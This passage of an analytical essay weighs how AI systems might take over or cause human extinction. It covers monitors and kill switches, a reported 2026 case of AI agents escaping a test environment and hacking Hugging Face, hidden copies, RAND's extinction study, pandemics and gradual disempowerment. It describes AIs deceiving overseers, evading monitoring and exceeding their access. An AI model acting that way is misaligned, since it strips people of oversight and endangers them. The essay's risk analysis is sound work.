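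| Stewart | Nearly 2 billion at most | The same, running cheap models |

Going by these figures, several hundred million is a reasonable number, and the hardware may arrive well before 2036. For comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the same question.

However, the figures don't measure quite the same thing. Karnofsky counted copies of a system that could do any remote job, all run by one developer. Epoch AI counted AI workers that match people only on tasks AI can already do, and Li and Bye counted chips that will belong to many owners. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI had only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably had less than half.

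Most of those chips will also be busy. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), but *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand is growing much faster than supply. A rogue system that needed a hundred million extra copies would have to take the capacity from paying customers, who would complain. Karnofsky's scenario avoids this problem because his AIs are already doing the customers' work and behave well until they see a chance to win.

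One objection to the idea that AI could take control is that many companies and governments will have AI, so the systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs all want something different from what humans want and are willing to cooperate to get it. Such cooperation is far from certain. It is most plausible among copies of a single model, which have had the same training, and much less plausible among systems that rival companies built with different methods. Even copies of one model would have to agree on a plan without any overseer reading their messages.

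### What small groups have done before

People who expect a takeover often point to small groups that overcame much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell about two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The English East India Company started as a trading firm and ended up ruling much of India, where it had its own army and collected taxes. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took Petrograd by seizing its railway stations, bridges and telephone exchange.

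None of these conquerors succeeded alone. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fought alongside Cortés, Pizarro arrived just as an Inca civil war was ending, and most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. This is decent evidence for part of Karnofsky's argument, that a small group can gain power by recruiting people and exploiting their divisions.

The comparison is poor in other ways. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, and the Spaniards didn't plan it. The conquerors could also feed themselves from the land and carry their own weapons, whereas an AI would need its opponents to keep the electricity on. The list includes only winners and leaves out the expeditions that starved and the plotters who went to prison. Even Cortés had to flee the Aztec capital in 1520 and needed a large native army to retake it. Much of the conquered population survived in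 all these cases, partly because the new rulers wanted its labour, so the cases are precedents for disempowerment rather than extinction.

Defenders of the analogy may be right that a superintelligence would have a far greater advantage over people than the Spaniards had over the Aztecs, since the Spaniards were no more intelligent. But their argument then depends on the size of the advantage, and we can't learn from conquests by humans what a larger one would achieve.

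### Intelligence is not power

Walsh's objection to the paperclip story was that permits, lawsuits and protesters would get in the way of even a very clever machine. In his article on the five scenarios, he compares the paperclip factories to data centres, which are already spreading across the planet and meeting growing opposition. He argues that "a lot of friction in the world" stops even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else, and the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful.

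Manufacturing would also slow an AI down. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed* argues that learning to mass-produce a discovery is a separate job from making it and confirming it by experiment, and takes a great deal of time and capital. On this view, AI would speed up many parts of the process but not automate all of it. An AI that designed a superb military robot would still need metal, motors, machine tools, trained workers and factory space to produce it in large numbers. It would also have to find out why early robots failed.

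Sienicki and Sienicki add that what a system can accomplish depends on the resources it can use, including money, data, tools and help from people. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it runs a port. A high score on an intelligence test is therefore a poor measure of how much power a system has.

These are good reasons to reject any story in which a system becomes clever one day and rules the world the next, but they are less convincing as reasons to think it could never gain power. Walsh's own example provides mixed evidence. Despite the protests, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Companies with money and political support have found ways through the planning system. The East India Company did much the same when it got the Mughal emperor to grant it the right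 to collect taxes in Bengal. Obstacles mostly delay, rather than stop, those who have willing human partners, and the dispute is about whether an AI could find and keep such partners.

### Why a system would need people, and for how long

Electricity, chip plants and repair are a harder problem, because a system would need them whatever permission it got. People run the power stations, mend the lines, deliver the fuel and replace broken parts, so the data centres would soon lose power if everyone died tomorrow. Advanced chips come from a few extremely complicated factories with suppliers all over the world.

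So a system that planned ahead and wanted to keep running would not kill people until machines could do all this work. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) likewise lists the ability to function without human maintainers among the features of an AI that could threaten humanity's existence. The delay would give people time to notice that something is wrong, and the system would have to help build an automated economy in full view of its owners.

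Needing human workers would only partly deter a system from harming people. It might need several million engineers, miners and technicians, but that would not give it a reason to spare the other eight billion people. It could also take control without killing anyone, since rulers have often depended on the labour of people who had no say in how they were ruled. A system whose only goal would be complete within a week might have no reason to keep the power on after that. A badly mistaken system might attack too early, killing a great many people and causing its own failure.

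How long software will need people to do physical work depends partly on progress in robotics. Google DeepMind and other companies are developing AI models that control robots. Factories have used robots for decades, but for repetitive work in places designed for it. Keeping a power station running is much harder because repair work largely involves fixing unexpected faults.

Small errors also add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a 20-step job about 67 per cent of the time and a 100-step job only about 13 per cent of the time. Robots also don't yet mine their own metals or build their own chips, so for now they depend on people almost completely. That dependence could shrink quickly if robotics improves as fast as software has, and the companies building robots are trying hard to make that happen.

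### Could people switch it off?

As long as the system depends on people, they control its electricity and could try to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this works for a model on known hardware. In other cases, people have to notice the danger in time, find all the parts of the system and stop them without causing something worse.

The first of these failed in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and spent three days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. OpenAI later acknowledged in a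 technical report that it had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has since rebuilt its alarm system. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is an improvement, although it is easier to design an alarm for a break-in that has already happened. Thirty minutes may also be too long for faster systems. An AI running at 50 times human speed, as AI 2027 forecasts, could do the equivalent of 25 hours of human thinking in that time.

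Anthropic's results are less encouraging. Axios reports that in a test with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The simulated attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the figures do not show how often ordinary misbehaviour would get through. But a capable system trying to avoid detection would presumably choose its methods just as carefully.

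Even when an attack is visible, people may not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the participants' main needs was to work out who was responsible. Officials who wrongly suspected a foreign government could lose valuable time, because they would respond very differently than if they suspected a program.

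#### Finding every copy

Powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. Some companies sell partial substitutes. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, stops an agent and blocks the credentials it needs to reach other systems. This helps against an agent that depends on those credentials, but it would do little about a copy running on someone else's computers.

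Suppose investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each hidden copy, independently of the others. If there were 20 copies, they would find all of them about 36 per cent of the time. If there were 100, they would find all of them less than 1 per cent of the time. One surviving copy wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, since it would need money, helpers and hardware to recover, but the search would have to continue.

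Copies of an AI are easier to find because they need specialised hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Those two governments therefore have authority over most of the places where large numbers of copies could run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only while their licence is valid. Axios notes that the countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate to put the mechanism in all of them, and that existing versions would need protection against sophisticated tampering.

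Hidden copies of an AI may become harder to find over time. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year. If all of that came from needing less hardware, a system that needs 1,000 chips today would need about six in two years, which would be much easier to hide. But a more powerful system would probably still need a large installation, so small hidden copies might be years behind the best systems people were using to look for them.

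#### The cost of switching off

Even if people found the system, they might be unwilling to stop it. If hospitals, banks and electricity grids come to rely on an AI system, shutting it down could cause serious harm within hours. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to intervene but no workable alternative. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem in November 2023. After it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The remedy for software is to keep independent backups and people who know how to do the work without the system, but this costs money every year and seems wasteful until it is needed.

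Vermeer considers the most extreme case, in which a hostile AI has already spread across the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. The paper examines three measures the United States might take alone at short notice: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

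Setting off nuclear weapons high above the ground to disable computers with electromagnetic pulses would be a poor way to stop the AI. Strong effects reach only a fairly small area below each explosion, so covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside, while damage to power grids could cripple people's efforts to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and launch their own weapons in response.

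Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it has no central switch. It has more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links, and many of these are outside American control. A capable AI might find routes around a partial shutdown. People would also lose much of what they use to run finance, industry and emergency services, and would have to coordinate their response without the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and someone would still have to remove it from every infected machine.

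Vermeer considers the third measure more promising, though highly speculative. Some programs would spread through computers and use up the resources that the rogue AI needs, while others would find and delete it. The latter would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might be just as hard to control, and tight restrictions might make it lose.

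Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable defence once an AI has spread around the world, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. This conclusion does not apply to an AI that is still in a few known buildings. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. Another RAND paper, quoted in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, argues more optimistically that people can "design practical safeguards" to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Such safeguards would also work against human attackers, so they would be worth having even if no AI ever tried to take over.

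## Could an AI kill every human being?

Even if people failed to stop a hostile AI system, killing every human being would still be extremely difficult. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined how difficult it would be in a 2025 RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered.

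To test this, they assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They examined three routes that people commonly see as threats to human existence: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis like this, but ruling out three would not prove it, because there could be a fourth. The team ruled out only nuclear war. It could not rule out pandemics, and it called the climate scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Anyone who cites the study as proof that AI could not cause extinction has misread it.

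### How few survivors would be enough

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000, which is 200 times the 4,000 who might be enough for recovery. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995 per cent, or all but one person in every two million.

This comparison somewhat overstates the survivors' prospects. If they were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor and a city of 10 million would have about a thousand. They would have to find each other and then feed themselves without a working economy. The RAND team warns that such a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could remain high even if enough people survived the initial catastrophe.

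But the calculation also assumes that everyone catches the disease. Suppose one person in a thousand never does, because they live somewhere remote or their community closes itself off in time. That adds about 8 million survivors, ten times as many as the disease would spare, and they would still have their families, tools and food stores. A deadlier disease would not reduce their number. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept arriving ships in quarantine and recorded no deaths, while nearby Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

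### Nuclear war

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. If an AI launched them all, each would have to kill about 670,000 people on average to leave nobody alive, and people are much too spread out for that. The smoke would threaten far more people than the blasts, because it would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Even so, some people would probably survive. Vermeer reports that the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

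The team considered several ways an AI might cause such a war. A government might give AI models a part in launch decisions, or an AI might deceive officials with propaganda or false technical data, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), points out that the full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and dismisses them as causes of extinction only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The finding doesn't justify complacency about involving AI with nuclear weapons, since a war could kill billions of people without meeting RAND's standard.

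### Altering the climate

The team thinks ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people would move to wherever they could still live, even to the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide. Industry can produce them in bulk, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

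Remoteness would not protect people from a changed climate. A village that had avoided every infection would still share the same atmosphere as everyone else, so the climate route is a better candidate for true extinction than the other two.

AI's role in this is much less clear, as the team admits. The AI would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a huge scale and hide both the work and its purpose. Atmospheric scientists are good at detecting such activity. In 2018 they reported that somebody was releasing a banned industrial gas, after detecting an increase in emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year. A secret stockpile of 300 million tonnes would release 30,000 tonnes if just one part in 10,000 leaked. The AI might falsify the measurements, but it would have to do so in many countries at once, while also explaining away the factories.

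### The dispute over engineered pandemics

The RAND team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone who caught them, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves. An AI would have to find and kill these people separately, which the team thought would require robots with general abilities. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could hire or persuade people to do its work. That might be enough to start a pandemic, but an AI could not kill everyone this way, because the last people working for it would still be alive.

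Biologists and biosecurity researchers disagree about whether anyone could design pathogens like these. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on the blog Noahpinion in early 2026, the economist Noah Smith imagined a terrorist getting an AI to design a hundred viruses, each far more contagious than COVID-19 and fatal to 90 per cent of the people it infects. The AI would make the viruses by breaking into automated laboratories. Smith said he didn't know whether this was possible and admitted that he was not an expert in biology.

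Claus Wilke, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, has designed viruses on a computer. Belshaw quotes him in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke argues that there is generally a trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads. Seasonal flu spreads easily among people, while bird flu causes more severe disease but spreads poorly. Nobody has done the basic science needed to escape this trade-off, and Wilke says that believing an AI could do it without long and expensive experiments is like religion.

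Wilke adds that the viruses with the highest fatality rates are not the ones that kill the most people. COVID-19 killed millions, but most cases were mild enough that many people ignored it and passed it on. Wilke considers it "near perfect as a pandemic supervirus" and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage. Wilke is also confident that, for at least a few decades, nobody needs to worry about an attack that kills millions.

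*Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, an essay by eurydicelives, supports Wilke on the need for experiments. It argues that the bottlenecks in biology are mostly equipment, materials and time, which more intelligence would not remove. Several steps in making a biological product fail more than 10 per cent of the time. Even if every step failed only 10 per cent of the time, a 30-step process would succeed on the first attempt only about 4 per cent of the time. A patient attacker could repeat the failed steps, but each repetition costs money, takes time and gives suppliers or colleagues another chance to ask questions.

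One reader of the essay replied that the real danger would come later, when AI designs most biological research and robots or people who barely understand it do the work. Nobody would then be well placed to ask those questions. This is a serious reply because it makes the argument about detection depend on how laboratories change over the next decade or two, but it doesn't change how fast cells grow.

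Wilke's claim about COVID-19 is much harder to defend. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population, while COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent. Medicine has improved since 1918, but the comparison gives little reason to think COVID-19 was close to a biological limit.

Other researchers deny that natural diseases set any such limit. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "we can do worse than nature", just as engineers make materials much stronger than any natural one. A biosecurity researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* cites a saying from computer security that a system vulnerable to accidents is helpless against deliberate attack. COVID-19 was not deliberate and killed fewer than 1 per cent of those infected,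 but it still set back global development by a couple of years.

These are analogies, and a stronger material doesn't have to survive in one human body and then infect another. But Moulange's point has some merit. Evolution favours viruses that spread, whether or not they kill, so the absence of a virus that is both extremely deadly and extremely contagious is only weak evidence that one is impossible. An engineered virus would also keep evolving after its release, so its maker could not be sure that it would stay as deadly as intended.

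Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes two pieces of direct evidence about how much AI helps. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting. In a trial, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks with help from either a leading AI model of mid-2025 or the ordinary internet. Only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. The participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource.

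The two results are compatible, since people can receive excellent advice and still do laboratory work badly. Both results concern models that are now well out of date. Both also concern people using AI, whereas a superintelligence acting for itself could direct experienced technicians, as long as the technicians did not realise what they were making.

Transformer also offers the reassurance that biological attacks are very rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Most people with the skill evidently don't want to use it this way. That is good news about human terrorists, but it is irrelevant to RAND's question because the team assumed from the start that the AI wanted to kill everyone.

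### What the AI-designed viruses can do

In August 2026 *Science* published work by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, who had used AI to design complete viruses. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and cannot infect people. An Earth.com story republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, *AI can now create viruses from scratch*, had a headline that wrongly placed the technology "one step away from the perfect biological weapon".

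According to Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times, the team made the viruses using Evo, a model they had trained on genetic sequences from across the living world, in the way that companies train chatbots on text. They then trained it further on one well-studied bacteriophage and about 15,000 of its closest relatives. Evo produced 700,000 candidate genomes, and the team built 285 of them. Sixteen of those gave rise to working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural virus.

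The designs were new, but more than 90 per cent similar to known bacteriophages, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*. The team had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

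The Stanford team has designed a virus with AI, which Wilke called "virtually impossible". Wilke presumably meant a virus dangerous to people, and the experiment is only modest evidence that AI could design one. Evo had thousands of the virus's close relatives to learn from, and the researchers could check whether a design worked by looking for clear spots in a dish of bacteria. Even so, about 94 per cent of the genomes they built failed. A test in a dish also cannot show how a new virus would spread through a human population.

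Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that nobody knows whether an AI model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it or could work it out from more general data. Restricting access to the specific data would be a useful defence if the model needs it, but a much weaker one if the model can extrapolate. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to protect a narrow band of risky biological data and leave the rest open.

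### Four capabilities, and no accidents

Whichever route it took, the RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to survive and keep acting without people to maintain it.

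If the AI lacked any one of them, the attempt would fail. Managing without people would be especially difficult for an AI that starts a pandemic, because the team expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down before the AI had reached the isolated communities. This requirement seems less important for the climate route, since gases already in the atmosphere would keep trapping heat after all computers had stopped. The Sociable's summary of the minimum requirements for that route leaves it out.

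Vermeer also writes that none of these outcomes could happen by accident, since each would take a long series of deliberate and difficult steps. This is a problem for the argument that a superintelligence would destroy humanity out of indifference. An indifferent system might well kill people in its way, but it would have little reason to seek out a fishing village on a remote island, unless its activities made the whole planet uninhabitable. The team says that nobody could heat the Earth that much unintentionally, because it would require hiding the work from human observers, but this reasoning holds only while there are observers who could intervene.

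Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". He opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. The last three would make it harder for a hostile AI to cause human extinction, and would also help against human threats.

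The team acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several routes. A disease would not have to kill quite as many people if a nuclear attack then hit the places where survivors had gathered. Two disasters that each killed 99 per cent of people would together kill 99.99 per cent only if surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other. In reality the same remote places would tend to escape both, so the combined death toll would be lower than that.

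The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND doesn't explain why a superintelligence would limit itself to these three routes, and argues that the AI would take control before killing everyone. Smith suggests another route at Noahpinion. AI could disable the software that runs tractors, harvesters and food-processing machinery, and people would begin to starve within weeks. Smith worries about this less than about viruses, because a rival company's AI could probably repair the software. Such an attack would also spare many of the hundreds of millions of people who already grow their own food by hand.

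## Could humanity lose control first and be harmed later?

RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors rarely try to do that, so an AI could take control of the world while killing far fewer people. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants.

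On this view, an AI only has to break people's ability to resist. It could then cause their extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Control would remove several obstacles that RAND identified, though the AI would still need a reason to kill everyone. An AI that already governed the world would not have to hide chemical plants from inspectors, and it could spend a century looking for the last island villages.

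### The Dutch surrender

The bombing was only part of why the Dutch surrendered. German troops had invaded four days earlier and were already in Rotterdam, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. Even counting everyone killed in the fighting, the Dutch lost only about 0.05 per cent of their population. But the bombs were so effective because an army was there to occupy the country. An AI that could destroy cities but not hold them would make a weaker threat. It might still succeed, since Japan surrendered in 1945 before any foreign army had landed on its main islands. But by then the war had killed around 4 per cent of the Japanese population.

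The Germans also wanted Dutch factories, food and workers, so most people could expect to survive a surrender. An AI that depended on human labour could offer similar terms. If it had robots to do the work, people would have less reason to believe that surrender would save them, and might fight longer.

The surrender was also temporary. The Dutch government escaped to London, and Allied armies had freed the whole country by May 1945. Humanity has no allies elsewhere, which would make a worldwide defeat harder to reverse, but an AI would also have to defeat every country that could help another. Taking permanent control would therefore require much more harm than the 0.01 per cent figure suggests, though probably still far less than extinction.

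The occupation supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender does. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, with the help of detailed population records kept by Dutch officials. The Germans could not have done this in the first week of the invasion, before control of the country gave them the time and the means. But they also had a motive to murder Jews, and had no plan to kill the rest of the population.

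### Handing over control

People could also lose control without being attacked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. Companies need staff, governments need taxpayers, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI takes over the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. Voting and buying also become less effective, because people without wages have little to spend and politicians have less to fear from them.

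Competition could push companies to stop reviewing their AIs' decisions even if nobody wanted that result. Suppose that having people review an AI's decisions adds 5 per cent to a company's costs, in an industry where profit margins are 3 per cent. Once its rivals stop reviewing, the company must stop too or lose money. Every manager might prefer that all the companies keep the reviews, but none can bring that about alone. Generals face a similar choice if an enemy's automated weapons react faster than a human officer can.

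The process need not make people poor, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of wealth and influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. If the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of it falls from 60 to 6 per cent, they become ten times richer. But if demand from machines raises the price of land fiftyfold, people can afford only a fifth as much land as before. If they could no longer afford somewhere to grow food, cheap entertainment and medicine would not help them much.

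*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, compares this future to states that live on oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after them. The paper exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. These countries are better examples of how people can live fairly comfortably with little political power. Norway has also earned a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and remains one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government stops depending on its workers. Norway's example is weaker evidence about a world in which AI also runs the institutions.

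Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly, and these differ from what people want. A police force might tell its AI to reduce complaints about crime. At first the AI would do this mostly by preventing crime, but it might later find that hiding failures and discouraging complaints worked better. People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct without relying on more AI, which would also have measurable goals.

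Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People really would get richer for a while, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

This could all happen without a misaligned AI plotting against people. Each system could do what its developers intended, while the combined effect is one nobody chose. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes this as a problem that could remain even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power. Making each system obey its owner would not solve it, because the owners are themselves under competitive pressure.

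Christiano's second scenario does involve misaligned systems. Training might produce some that seek influence for its own sake, and they would do well in tests because that would gain them more influence. They would behave well until people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. That point would probably come first during a war or disaster. People could also lose control without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carried it out, and their attempts to respond might fail for the same reason.

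By then it could be too late to reverse the arrangement. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano said that AI systems would be doing almost everything and would not want people to take back control. People would also have no other way to get the work done.

### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows the process. Jedlička points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or power might organise against it years before it could do either.

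The likelihood of opposition is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but opposition doesn't always work, and its chances depend on when it comes. A strike, for example, loses its power once machines can replace the strikers. People therefore have the most leverage early on, when the harm is hardest to see. A serious conflict could also make things worse, for example if frightened governments gave AI more control over their armies.

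*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might not notice a loss of influence over their culture. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changed the culture, people might experience this as a change in their own tastes. Elections and boycotts would not help people who felt that nothing was wrong. This is possible but very difficult to test, because a contented population would look much the same whether AI had given people what they wanted or changed what they wanted. Books, churches and television have also changed people's values, and nobody thinks every such change was a loss of control.

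Having a person nominally in charge may not keep humans in control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will have to compete with people working with AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams work faster but their work reflects the person's values less and less, important work could gradually stop serving what people care about, even while humans still approve it.

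Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the comments on Christiano's essay that a halfway state would last. He argued that if people still had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would use them to fix the others, and if they had lost the ability to fix things, they would soon lose everything else. He also thought Christiano's understated language misled readers, since AI systems would end up controlling the robot armies. Christiano accepted that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. On that timetable, the gradual route is mainly a way for people to lose their last chance to prevent a forcible takeover.

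Another commenter objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. Every national leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that doesn't make it likely that they all will. A reply cited China's warlord era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders seized power for themselves with little coordination. This example shows that such a breakdown is possible, but China's central government was already very weak.

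Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI does not yet disempower people, because they may still be able to take it back. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on a reason why people would permanently lose that option in nearly every important area. Competition is a plausible reason, but countries have sometimes agreed to limit profitable technologies, as when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

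### What would an AI in control do with people?

Suppose AI systems took control, by force or otherwise. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things, and it could block or consume the Sun while collecting solar energy. People would also be a threat because they might build another superintelligence.

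Soares compares people to horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, as cars and tractors replaced them. Most of those that remain are kept because some people like horses. Owners reduced the population largely by breeding fewer horses, so the comparison suggests a dwindling human population at least as much as a massacre.

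An AI would have little reason to kill people for the energy in living things. Soares recalls from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, so an AI could wait and collect the sunlight instead. Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks people would be more likely to die because rapid industrial growth wrecked the climate.

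The danger people posed to the AI would depend on its power. For an AI only slightly stronger than humanity, killing most people might be the easiest way to win or to stay in control. A far stronger one could watch them instead. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take very little of such an AI's resources. Soares thinks that killing people would still be easier than building a monitoring system people could never evade.

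#### The price of sparing people

Christiano estimates that killing people would gain an AI between one billionth and one trillionth more resources. The main disadvantage of sparing them is delay, because the AI would have to protect the environment or build shelters before expanding its industry. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. A year is less than a billionth of a future that lasts several billion years. Christiano adds that people would happily spend a trillionth of their combined income, about $100 a year, on many things they barely care about.

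Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, the institute he founded, that being able to spare Earth's sunlight gives an AI no reason to do so. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who would like it. This is a good answer to the claim that people would be safe just because space is large, but it doesn't address Christiano's argument that the AI might care about people a little.

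Even then, much depends on how the AI cares. Suppose it could reach a billion galaxies, and sparing Earth meant giving up the equivalent of one. If it valued a living Earth at 1 and each galaxy at 1,000, it would sacrifice Earth however many galaxies it had. If it instead set aside a billionth of whatever it owned for the people who were there first, it would spare them. Greenblatt has in mind the second kind of caring, which he finds fairly natural because people often show it. But we can only guess whether AI training would produce it.

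The claim that an AI could spare humanity using few resources also depends on the AI being patient and having no rivals. In a race between AI systems, one that delayed by a few days could lose a large share of all resources to the others. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

#### Bargains

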